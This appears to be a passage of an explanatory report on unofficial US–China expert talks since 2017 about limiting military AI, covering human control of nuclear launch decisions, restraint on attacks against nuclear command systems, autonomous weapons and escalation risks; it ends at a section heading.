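# Proposed US–China Limits on Military AI from Unofficial Expert Talks

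## The proposals, the systems they concern and the terms needed

Since 2017, American and Chinese experts have met outside official channels to discuss how their armed forces can use artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital tools without unintentionally starting a nuclear war. The talks, and the writing around them, have produced proposals for no-go areas, which are uses, targets or places that both sides would agree to put off limits to AI or AI-enabled weapons. The main proposals would keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, prohibit attacks on and interference with each country's early-warning and nuclear command systems, and restrain autonomous craft near the other side's forces. Autonomous craft are uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines that can choose some of their actions without a human operator.

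A crisis over Taiwan shows what each proposal would forbid. Suppose Chinese satellites pick up what looks like a salvo of missiles heading for China. The rule on launch decisions would forbid software to fire back without a person's order. It would not cover a program that sharpens satellite images, but it is much less clear whether it would cover one that tells the leader the attack is almost certainly real. The rule on command systems would forbid American hackers to plant code in the network that carries the satellite data to Beijing, and Chinese hackers to do the same to American radars. In its strictest form, it would also forbid them to enter those systems just to look around. The restraint on autonomous craft would apply days earlier, when an uncrewed boat's software steers it toward a destroyer. It might require the boat to keep its distance, or a person to approve the approach.

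The two governments have agreed on part of this. In the Lima statement of November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### From sensor to launch order

A nuclear command system is everything leaders use to receive warning of an attack and control their nuclear forces. Specialists call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a paper by American and Chinese researchers, defines it broadly enough to include the power supplies. A country cannot keep a promise to leave such a system alone without knowing what belongs to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, cites an estimate that the American one contains 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

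The American sequence begins with infrared satellites that detect missile launches and ground radars that track the missiles in flight. A warning and assessment system combines their data to determine whether North America, US forces or US allies are under attack. It uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is less likely to cause a false alarm.

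If the warning points to an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense. The president alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces explains. Advisers may give advice, but they must then transmit and carry out the president's order. Hardened communications satellites and relay aircraft help carry orders to bombers, missile silos and submarines.

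In China, the launch order comes from the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi that commands the armed forces. More has to happen before a launch, because China keeps most of its warheads away from its missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, set out the six stages that analysts have pieced together: everyday readiness, three rising grades of alert, a preparatory order that gives units their timing, and the formal order to launch. At the highest grade of alert, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but they can use it only once the formal order arrives.

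AI could be used at any of these points, to sort satellite signals, judge whether an attack is real, draft options for the leader, or pass on and execute the order. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, separates the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons from the equipment, people and procedures that carry it out. He lists five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the leader has decided. A ban on AI in the launch decision plainly covers deciding and probably covers part of directing the forces. It leaves monitoring and planning open to AI, and those determine what the leader believes when making the decision.

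Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, considers automated launch authority the gravest risk but also a fairly easy one to prohibit. He finds it harder to deal with AI that influences a launch decision from outside the formal system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to help assess an adversary's intentions, and the assessment might reach nuclear planners without mentioning the model. People also tend to trust machines too much under time pressure and stress, a tendency known as automation bias.

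It is hard to establish how far AI has already been built into nuclear command systems, because every nuclear state keeps its system secret. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any of them intended to put AI directly into these systems or into formal decision procedures. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), consider it clear that machine learning already contributes to many nuclear command systems. They report an assumption that it is mainly used for support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and is kept out of targeting and launch authority. Nobody outside the governments can check this assumption.

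### What human control can mean

Nearly every proposal relies on the phrase "human control", but experts dispute how much human involvement it requires. The usual terms describe three arrangements, illustrated here by a program that detects missile launches. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so an officer has to confirm an alarm before it goes to the president. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, so the alarm goes out automatically but an officer can cancel it on its way. With a human out of the loop, no person has any part, and the alarm goes to the president without review. Even an officer in the loop may add little if he has a minute to decide and no other source to consult.

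Commitments to human control also differ in which actions they cover. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning stage. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes unofficial talks between the Washington research institute and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The common ground there was narrower, with both teams accepting that humans must keep control of, and responsibility for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that produced the warning but left the choice to the president could satisfy that understanding and still raise questions under the US policy.

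### Entanglement and inadvertent escalation

Nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. The US Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, for instance, carry communications for both, and China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An attacker who wants only to win the conventional fight may therefore hit something the other side needs for nuclear retaliation.

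Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows more violent through acts not meant to have that effect. Entanglement can cause it, and this is much of the argument for sparing command systems. Computer intrusions pose a related problem because a defender may be unable to tell code left by a spy from preparation for sabotage.

### Two unequal nuclear forces

The United States has about six times as many usable warheads as China. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a table they have since updated to the beginning of 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate a military stockpile of 3,700 warheads for the United States, about 1,770 of them deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, and 620 for China, 34 of them deployed. These are all outside estimates, and the Chinese ones are less certain because China has never published the size of its arsenal.

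The gap between the Chinese and American nuclear stockpiles is closing slowly. China has built some 350 new missile silos in recent years, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would still be only about a quarter of the current American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues could reach the Pentagon's current count of more than 600 only by assigning many warheads to the new silos, but they have not seen missiles being widely loaded there in commercial satellite images.

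Because China has a smaller nuclear force, its main concern, according to Perkovich and colleagues, is that the United States seeks the means to strike Chinese nuclear weapons first and then blunt whatever retaliation remains. The United States bases its policy toward Russia on mutual vulnerability, the recognition that each side could devastate the other whatever happened, but it has not done so with China. Shanahan notes that AI could sharpen China's worry if it made submarines and mobile missile launchers, which countries count on to survive a first strike, easy to find. A larger arsenal might ease the worry, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest it could make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact.

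No first use is a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China makes this pledge without conditions, while the United States makes no such pledge. Americans have reasons to doubt how firm China's pledge is. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have privately said in earlier years that a conventional attack on the country's nuclear forces would entitle it to respond with nuclear weapons. The same analysts nonetheless find little evidence that Beijing has abandoned the policy.

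Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons once an incoming attack is detected, before it lands. It can leave leaders only minutes to decide, compared with the days or weeks they might have in a slower crisis. The Pentagon sees China's new silos and early-warning satellites, of which it probably had five by early 2025, as signs of a move to this posture. Kristensen and colleagues think the same equipment could just as well protect China's forces from a surprise attack without any such change. They also describe a 2021 drill in which a Chinese missile battalion, told that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes, launched immediately instead of evacuating. Outsiders don't know whether that unit had a nuclear role. A country can promise no first use and still launch on warning, since the other side will have fired first, but only if the warning is true. China's no-first-use pledge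 therefore depends as much on the quality of warning data, and of any AI that interprets them, as on its leaders' intentions.

American worries center more on allies than on a surprise Chinese nuclear attack. Under extended deterrence, the United States promises to defend countries such as Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Perkovich and colleagues report that American strategists see China's growing cyber, conventional and nuclear forces as a way to undermine those guarantees. According to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*, Japan, South Korea and Australia have also voiced concern about changes in Chinese nuclear weapons. So an American official weighing a limit on operations near China has to consider how Tokyo or Seoul would react, as well as Beijing.

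### Limits and confidence-building measures

A no-go area restricts what a military may do. A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that one side misreads the other, without limiting either side's forces. Hotlines and advance notice of missile tests are the standard examples, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) treats both as less formal than arms control. In September 2024, China notified the United States, France and other countries before an intercontinental missile test, but not Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer to the launch site. Some of the ideas in the unofficial talks are confidence-building measures, so governments can accept them without giving up any capability.

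### How to read unofficial talks

A Track II dialogue brings together experts and former officials who do not negotiate for their governments; official talks are called Track I. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) began a joint project in 2017 on cyber threats to nuclear command systems, in which AI was one of several complications.

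Participants often have close ties to their governments. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. The Carnegie–SIIS teams consulted experts including a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command and professors at the Chinese military's National Defense University. Participants can tell their governments what the other side may accept, but they cannot commit either government to it.

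The meetings are confidential, and the public record consists of joint texts, papers by one side, participants' own essays and one public webinar. Joint texts carry the most authority. The Carnegie and SIIS teams translated and proofread their 2021 paper word by word in English and Chinese, so both are responsible for its contents. But a proposal can appear in a joint text without both teams' support. The 2021 paper raises the possibility of a formal promise not to intrude into core nuclear command systems. It also reports that Chinese participants generally welcomed such restraint, while American experts largely thought it inadvisable or impractical. Similarly, the glossary of AI terms that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published in August 2024 has no shared definitions for its first six terms, which include "autonomous weapons systems". For these, the teams compared definitions from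 the two governments' agencies.

The Brookings article on human control of nuclear use is an American account of what both teams agreed. Kahl repeated the claim at a public event in January 2025 with Chinese participants on the panel, which lends it some support. The transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), otherwise records individual views. Qian Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, said she personally believed the dialogue had met its original aims, and added that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. The transcript is machine-made and barely corrected (it prints "air" for "AI"), so its exact wording deserves little weight. Participants also have an interest in showing that their talks had influence. Kahl spoke with pride of Biden and Xi endorsing a principle from the dialogue, which shows that the endorsement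 came after the dialogue but not whether the dialogue caused it.

An idea that one participant puts forward in an essay or on a panel represents only that person's view, even if the person leads a team. Analysts outside the talks have also made proposals, some more detailed than anything the two teams have published. These are evidence of what specialists consider workable, but not of what Chinese and American participants have been willing to sign. A proposal's absence from the public record is the hardest evidence to interpret, because the teams may have privately discussed and rejected many ideas that neither has mentioned in public.

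## 2019–2020: off-limits targets, data and places

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a conference session on AI that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Qian Xiao recalled at the 2025 Brookings webinar that Brookings then asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua center, whether the two institutions could discuss AI and national security. The teams met for a day in Beijing in October 2019, for a day in Munich in February 2020, and by video in October 2020.

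The two teams kept the discussions confidential until December 2020. Most public information about them comes from *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), a pair of essays by the two team leaders. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, was president of Brookings at the time. The teams published no joint text on these three meetings.

Allen listed four subjects, all as questions: off-limits targets, proportionality and human oversight, off-limits data, and the building of international norms. He reported that both teams affirmed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, that the weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the dialogue should continue. The teams discussed off-limits lists, but these three points include no target, place or type of data, and neither team is on record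 as accepting a list.

The two teams also both worried that machine-learning systems fail in ways people do not expect or understand. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI fails. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said at the 2025 webinar that if each country believes the other is ignorant of these failures and careless about them, each has a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up. He thought the memos had weakened that argument, though he was judging his own project.

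### Off-limits targets and "AI-free zones"

The first question was whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, and whether some places should be closed to them. Fu feared that technical flaws could make strikes hard to contain, killing civilians and possibly widening the conflict.

International law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so a list of schools and hospitals would add little. A new list would matter more for targets that are lawful to attack but dangerous to hit, such as early-warning radars for nuclear missiles. Such a list would be hard to write for weapons like Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find, attack and destroy radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. To obey the list, a Harpy would have to distinguish early-warning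 radars from air-defense radars. The country that owned the radars would have to disclose what their signals look like, which militaries normally keep secret. An enemy might also suspect that country of making ordinary radars imitate the protected ones.

The rule would also need a justification for singling out AI. If it covered only AI-enabled weapons, a navy could still destroy the early-warning radar with an ordinary missile that an officer had aimed. Limiting the rule to AI makes sense if the danger is a machine's mistake, but it makes little sense if the danger is the other side's reaction to losing the radar, because that side would lose it whichever weapon was used.

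An AI-free zone would replace the list of targets with a boundary on a map. A weapon would only have to determine its own position, which is easier than recognizing a target. But the governments would have to agree on the boundary, and they already dispute who may operate where in the waters around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. They would also have to decide whether a crewed destroyer could enter if its defenses used AI. They could not easily check compliance, since a boat steered by software can look the same as one a person steers by radio. Neither Fu nor Allen named a zone, and later proposals for autonomous craft relied more on keeping a distance from ships and aircraft.

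### Proportionality and human oversight

The second subject was how to keep AI-enabled weapons from escalating a conflict by accident. Fu invoked proportionality in two legal senses. Under the law on how wars are fought, the civilian harm expected from an attack must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Under the law on when a country may use force, an act of self-defense must be in keeping with the attack it answers. Software that sank a patrol boat in response to a warning shot, far from any civilians, could meet the first requirement but violate the second.

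Speed makes such a mistake more dangerous, because a second machine may respond before anyone has understood what the first one did. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (朱, 2021), a paper on the risks of military AI by Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at the Tsinghua center, describes a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. In the game, the United States and China deployed large numbers of uncrewed systems in East Asia. With little communication and a fast-moving battlefield, the players lost control of the crisis and ended up in a local war. The game shows one way a war could start, but it doesn't measure how likely that is.

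A useful rule would have to specify which decisions need a person and how much time and information that person must have. Fu wrote that countries need to set a threshold for human involvement, but the phrase both teams affirmed, "appropriate human oversight or control", does not set one. Allen added that oversight was needed "particularly given the technical limitations of those systems", so a government could argue for less oversight as the systems improve.

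Gardels described the agreement in stronger terms in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, writing that the shared concerns included making sure human commanders are "always in the loop". He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, one of the dialogue's sponsors, but Allen's account is closer to the source and contains no such promise. Fu also went further, writing that countries should prohibit decision aids "not cognizant of responsibility or risk", but Allen did not report any agreement on this. Taken literally, such a ban could rule out all decision-support software, since no program understands responsibility.

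### The five-level scale

The Chinese team proposed grading weapons by autonomy into five levels, which Fu listed as semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The grading was meant to clarify the human role at each level so that governments could manage the weapons accordingly. Fu did not define the levels and Allen did not mention them, so there is no sign that the American team accepted the proposal.

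The names resemble those that engineers use for levels of automation in self-driving cars. A car with conditional automation drives itself but may ask a person to take over. A highly automated car doesn't need a person to take over within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city.

If the weapons scale worked the same way, the rating of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, would depend on whether the scale measured what the drone can do or how its crew uses it. According to Just Security, the Altius can recognize and track targets, coordinate with other drones and carry out a whole mission by itself, which would put it at the fourth level or higher. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that in practice the operator still decides whether to attack each target, which suggests the first or second level.

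Fu wrote of classifying "functional capabilities", which suggests that the scale would measure what the drone can do. If so, a promise to field nothing above the third level would forbid the Altius even if a person approved every shot. If the scale measured how the drone is used, each country would have to trust the other's operating orders, which it cannot see and a commander can change overnight. The scale might still have helped the teams understand each other. But their 2024 glossary contained no shared definition of "autonomous weapons systems", and a limit based on the scale would need one.

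### Off-limits data

The third subject involved two rules, one about a country's own training data and the other about its rival's. Training data are the examples, such as labeled satellite images, from which a machine-learning system learns to recognize things. Fu worried that another country could contaminate the data, causing a reconnaissance system to give false information that led commanders to move their forces. Allen described how corrupted data could similarly teach a targeting system to mistake civilian targets for military ones, or the reverse.

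Fu proposed that militaries collect their own country's data lawfully and in sufficient quantity, label it accurately and watch for contamination. These are sensible engineering practices, but neither country could confirm that the other followed them unless the militaries opened their data to each other, revealing which targets they were preparing to attack and which objects their software recognized badly. Zhu cites work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, which found that some important military uses generate little data and that small data sets can still produce good results. A minimum size requirement could exclude those systems without making the others safer.

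A ban on corrupting a rival's data conflicts with deception that the laws of war allow, such as camouflage, decoys and false information. The law forbids narrower kinds of trickery, such as pretending to surrender in order to kill. If Chinese troops placed inflatable missile launchers in a field, and American analysts labeled them as real launchers in satellite photographs used as training data, China would have corrupted an American data set just by using decoys. Neither military is likely to give up decoys.

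The ban could instead cover only break-ins, such as hackers changing the labels in an American database. The United States would have to notice the change, show that it was not an analyst's mistake, and establish who had made it. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist at SIIS, said at the 2025 webinar that existing cyberspace norms have the same problem. Without the technology to verify compliance, he said, countries end up accusing each other of breaking the rules.

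Allen's question suggests an even narrower ban, on making civilian targets look military or military targets look civilian. A country has little reason to make civilian sites in its own territory look military, since that would invite attacks on its own people. Both governments could therefore easily accept that half of the ban, but it would prevent very little. Banning the disguise of military targets as civilian might change what militaries do, but both governments would resist it because such disguise protects their forces and is close to camouflage.

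### Norm-building and the case against a total ban

The fourth subject was the role the United States and China should play in building international norms. It was meant to address the danger of an arms race in which each country deploys weapons too early because it expects the other to do so. Meserole said the organizers hoped norms would begin between the two leading powers and then spread, as he believed nuclear nonproliferation norms had. Fu wanted the two governments to begin official talks and to exchange and translate documents. According to Zheng's *China-US relations*, she also told a Tsinghua forum that she hoped for a "very inclusive" international governance committee.

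The teams kept their promise to continue talking. They had held 14 dialogues by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (肖, 孙, 2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, the Tsinghua center's report on AI in the two countries.

Fu explained why the talks did not pursue a total ban on weapons that can identify and kill people by themselves. Supporters of a ban argue that such weapons should not hold power over human life. She answered that a global consensus would be hard to reach, that any negotiations would be slow, and that the militarization of AI was "all but inevitable". She thought it more practical to hold AI-enabled weapons to existing international law. Allen wrote about norms and boundaries and did not mention a ban.

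Fu's forecast about the negotiations has held up so far. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few can block a decision. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian, Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules.

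Setting the ban aside may have been a mistake even if the forecast was correct. A treaty is hard to reach partly because major military powers resist it, so experts from two of those powers were treating their own governments' reluctance as fixed. Existing law also has gaps that a ban would fill. It prohibits attacks on civilians but doesn't specify how predictable a weapon must be before a commander may use it. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

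### What the two governments already had

American policy during the talks rested on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon amended in 2017 and reissued in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that leave the people who command and operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats in 2016 called it deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

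The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. To develop an autonomous weapon, Pentagon staff must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 version does not prohibit any particular weapon either. The American team was therefore not asking its government to do anything new when it affirmed appropriate human oversight.

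China took a different approach at the UN in April 2018, when it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but described them very narrowly. Its position paper listed features such as the absence of human control throughout a mission, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and an ability to learn that takes it beyond what people expect. Few militaries would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban on that description would restrict China little. It would not cover the Altius, which an operator can call off. According to Zhu, the frameworks that Chinese and American experts proposed at a Tsinghua forum in December 2021 generally had a similar core, prohibiting machines that evolve and attack people on their own, as well as the use of AI in nuclear weapons.

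Off-limits lists would have required much more of both governments. The United States would have had to give up the case-by-case judgment its policy depends on. Zhu notes that the United States had argued at the UN that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians by striking more precisely. He also quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, warning that the United States might have to reconsider keeping lethal decisions with people if its rivals gave them to machines. A zone near China would also have restricted American forces more than Chinese forces, because American forces would need to operate far from home in a war over Taiwan.

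China could already support a ban that left its own programs alone, so it had little reason to give up that position for a specific list. Chinese experts also doubted American restraint. Zhu complained that senior Pentagon officials promised to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions while the US Air Force used it to improve targeting on the B-2, a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (朱 and 苏, 2023) accused developed Western countries of using non-binding rules to secure an advantage. Allen also pointed out that the two governments had no sustained official talks on AI and national security in which to negotiate a list.

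Allen thought this was a reason to hurry. AI-enabled weapons were still immature in 2020, and he expected militaries to resist limits once they had paid for the weapons and built their plans around them. But a government that does not yet know what a weapon can do may also be unwilling to give it up in advance. Since then, militaries have moved closer to using such weapons. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed a drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security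 Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

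## 2021: a proposal not to attack nuclear command systems

While the Brookings–Tsinghua teams were discussing weapons, the Carnegie–SIIS teams were studying what could happen if hackers got into nuclear command systems. They held their first working meeting in Washington in March 2017 and met three more times in Beijing. They also ran seminars in Shanghai and Beijing and held more than ten sessions online. Perkovich and colleagues published the results in April 2021.

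The seven authors included George Perkovich and Ariel Levite of Carnegie, Lu Chuanying of SIIS, and Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor who had worked at Carnegie. The Chinese team also consulted two researchers at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Before starting, the participants made sure that both governments would welcome the project, although neither promised to endorse the findings. They used only public information, so they could describe how nuclear command systems work in general but not the specific weaknesses of the American or Chinese system.

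Four situations worried the participants most. In the first, a spy collects data inside the core of a nuclear command system. In the second, a spy enters connected equipment, such as a power network, perhaps without knowing that it has a nuclear role. In the third, one country attacks shared equipment for purely conventional reasons. In the fourth, there is no attack, but leaders who distrust the other country and doubt their own defenses blame that country for an accident. The participants agreed that the two governments could and should reduce these dangers, and that unintended escalation was the most important risk to address soon.

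### Reading an intruder's purpose

If Chinese technicians found foreign code in a computer that relays early-warning data during a standoff over Taiwan, they might not be able to tell whether someone had put it there to monitor the computer or to shut it down. An attacker has to explore a network from the inside before damaging it, and a spy explores it in the same way. Perkovich and colleagues quote a veteran cyber operator as saying, "when you are in, you are in".

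James Acton, who co-directs Carnegie's nuclear policy program but was not on either team, explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) why more analysis may not settle the question. He argues that even if the technicians proved that the code could only copy files, the flaw that let it in could also let in something worse until they found and fixed it. The proof also takes time, which leaders may not have in a crisis.

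Knowing that the intruder only wanted information might not calm anyone either, because code that revealed the positions of China's mobile missile launchers would help the United States destroy them. Acton points out that a commander who finds code in his network knows that some of his defenses have failed, while one who camouflages launchers against surveillance from above usually doesn't learn whether it worked unless someone attacks them.

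The technicians would also have to work out who planted the code. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Capable states can lay false trails. Whoever attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics apparently planted clues that imitated North Korean malware, and investigators eventually traced the attack to Russians. If Russia had placed code in an American warning system, the United States might blame China simply because it was confronting China at the time.

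A state might suspect an intrusion into its nuclear command system when none has occurred. A skilled attack could stay hidden until the victim tried to launch, so finding nothing in a network does little to rule one out. If a Chinese relay failed because of an old component, its operators might suspect hackers, especially, Acton notes, if their superiors would otherwise hold them responsible.

### Strikes on shared equipment

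Entanglement creates similar confusion in a conventional war, where countries may use missiles as well as cyberattacks. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, describes how each country could misread a strike on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. An American commander might bomb air-defense radars so that aircraft could reach the Chinese coast. Those radars also help protect China's nuclear forces, so Chinese leaders could think the United States was starting a campaign to disarm them. They might send mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, and American leaders might mistake this for preparation to fire.

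A Chinese strike could cause a similar mistake in Washington. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles and guide the defenses that shoot them down. If those defenses were stopping conventional missiles aimed at an American airbase in Japan, China might try to blind the satellites. Washington could then conclude that China was clearing the way for a nuclear strike. Acton describes the same sequence with Russia as the attacker and targets in Europe, and calls the mistake "misinterpreted warning".

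American war plans add another danger. The United States aims to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, which would require satellites and other sensors to find mobile launchers and intercept missiles. If China began disabling those sensors during a conventional war, American leaders might fear losing their chance to limit the damage and feel pressure to act while they still could.

In these cases, Acton thinks the two countries are more likely to threaten nuclear use or take other escalatory steps than to fire nuclear weapons. For example, the United States might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China to protect its remaining satellites. That would widen a war that both governments might have kept limited until then. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration also threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear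 command equipment.

Both militaries' conventional and nuclear forces may be sharing more equipment over time. The Pentagon plans to link the sensors and communications of all its services. Perkovich and colleagues report that defense officials expected the new network to be "intertwined" with nuclear command. China may already use a single command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles.

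### Pressure to act first

A leader who expects to lose the ability to order a launch may order one early. Acton doubts that hackers could remove that ability permanently. He compares a realistic cyberattack to a pause button, since nuclear states probably have several communication systems and could eventually find ways to launch without electronics. But even a pause could frighten a country whose missiles an enemy might destroy in the meantime, and that fear could cause escalation whether or not the attack would have worked.

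Governments may also respond in peacetime by loosening control of their nuclear weapons. They could remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use, fearing that hackers might use the locks to block an authorized launch. They could also let lower-ranking commanders launch if those commanders lose contact with the capital. Both steps make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

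Perkovich and colleagues acknowledge that a country that discovers intruders in its command system may instead become more cautious, because it doubts that its weapons will work. Nobody has tested either claim in a real nuclear crisis. The argument that intrusions could lead to escalation rests mainly on how the equipment works and how frightened leaders might behave. The 1998 break-in supports only one step of that argument, that officials can blame the wrong country.

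### The measures the teams examined

The study's first recommendation needs no agreement between the governments. For each proposed cyber operation, senior officials would consider how people at home and abroad would react to its discovery, whether the code might spread, whether an authorized chain of command controlled it, what intelligence they would lose if the other side found it, and whether it was legal. A plan to enter a Chinese electricity network, for instance, should reach someone who knows whether that network supplies a nuclear command post. Each government could conduct these reviews in secret, but telling the other that very senior officials must approve such operations would provide some reassurance.

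The participants also suggested that both countries treat some defensive improvements as stabilizing. China could add backup power supplies to its command system, make the system less dependent on computers, and keep it largely separate from the internet. Each country could reassure the other that it would not take steps that allow much faster launches, such as keeping warheads on missiles, giving local commanders launch authority, or practicing launch on warning.

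The most ambitious measure was a formal commitment not to enter the core of the other country's nuclear command system. It would have been broader than a promise not to attack, because it would also have forbidden spying through computer networks. The study sets out several versions:

- The two countries agree on a general description of what is off limits, which might include command posts, warning satellites and radars, nuclear weapons, the links between them, and their power supplies.
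- Each country names particular systems and gives the other a list.
- Neither country discloses anything in advance. If one finds an intruder in a system it considers vital, it tells the suspected government, which must withdraw or give a reassuring explanation.
- Any of these commitments applies only in peacetime.

A list would show the other military which targets matter most. The notification version avoids that at first, but each complaint would reveal that a particular computer was important and that its defenders had found the code. A peacetime commitment might reduce everyday suspicion, but it would end when fighting began, just as strikes on shared equipment became likely.

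Chinese participants generally welcomed these ideas because they thought restraint would reduce the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons and keep them on higher alert. They also suggested that China was not inclined to attack American command systems because they doubted it could do so as effectively as the United States could attack China's. If they were right, the United States would have given up an advantage by making the pledge, while China would have given up little.

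American participants largely opposed it, partly for that reason. They assumed that China would start any war, and they did not want to give up tools that could limit its ability to escalate. They also doubted that China would keep the promise and saw no reliable way to check. Later ideas face the same verification problem, including Colin Kahl's proposed pledge against AI interference with nuclear command systems. As a more modest step, the American experts proposed that their own government secretly study how its cyber operations might spread or alarm China.

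The study's other commitments are narrower:

- **Who decides.** Each country would declare that only the authority who could order nuclear use may order a deliberate attack on nuclear weapons or command systems during a conflict. This would cover cyberattacks as well as missiles. It would control who could order the attack, but it would still allow it.
- **Satellites.** The two governments could agree not to attack some or all of the satellites that provide strategic warning. They might ban spoofing, which feeds a satellite or its users false signals, while allowing jamming, which blocks signals. False signals are more likely to create a false alarm.
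- **Other hackers.** Each government would control groups that it directs, that operate from its territory or that use its tools, and would restrain close allies. Both teams agreed that third parties were extremely dangerous. The Americans favored this commitment, but the Chinese doubted that it was feasible at the time.
- **A shared warning.** Each government could declare that it would regard interference with its nuclear command system as a grave threat, and acknowledge that the other would feel the same. The study suggests that experts and officials consider this as an interim step.

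The satellite proposal comes closest to a pledge not to attack, and it would avoid the need to define a whole nuclear command system. But the study describes it only as worth exploring and does not record how each team viewed it. The joint text says the governments would be "well advised" to restrain threats to each other's command systems, by negotiation or on their own, but it does not commit both teams to any particular ban.

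The clearest point of agreement among all participants was that the two governments should quickly start a dialogue on cyber risks to nuclear command systems, although the Chinese worried that the United States, as the stronger side, might gain more from it. The participants suggested using existing channels, such as the hotline between the defense ministries, and expanding contacts between the two countries' computer emergency teams. Perkovich and Levite presented their conclusions to an American defense audience in Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. They urged leaders to supervise sensitive operations closely and have independent teams review them, but did not call for a pledge.

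### How a pledge could change what an intrusion means

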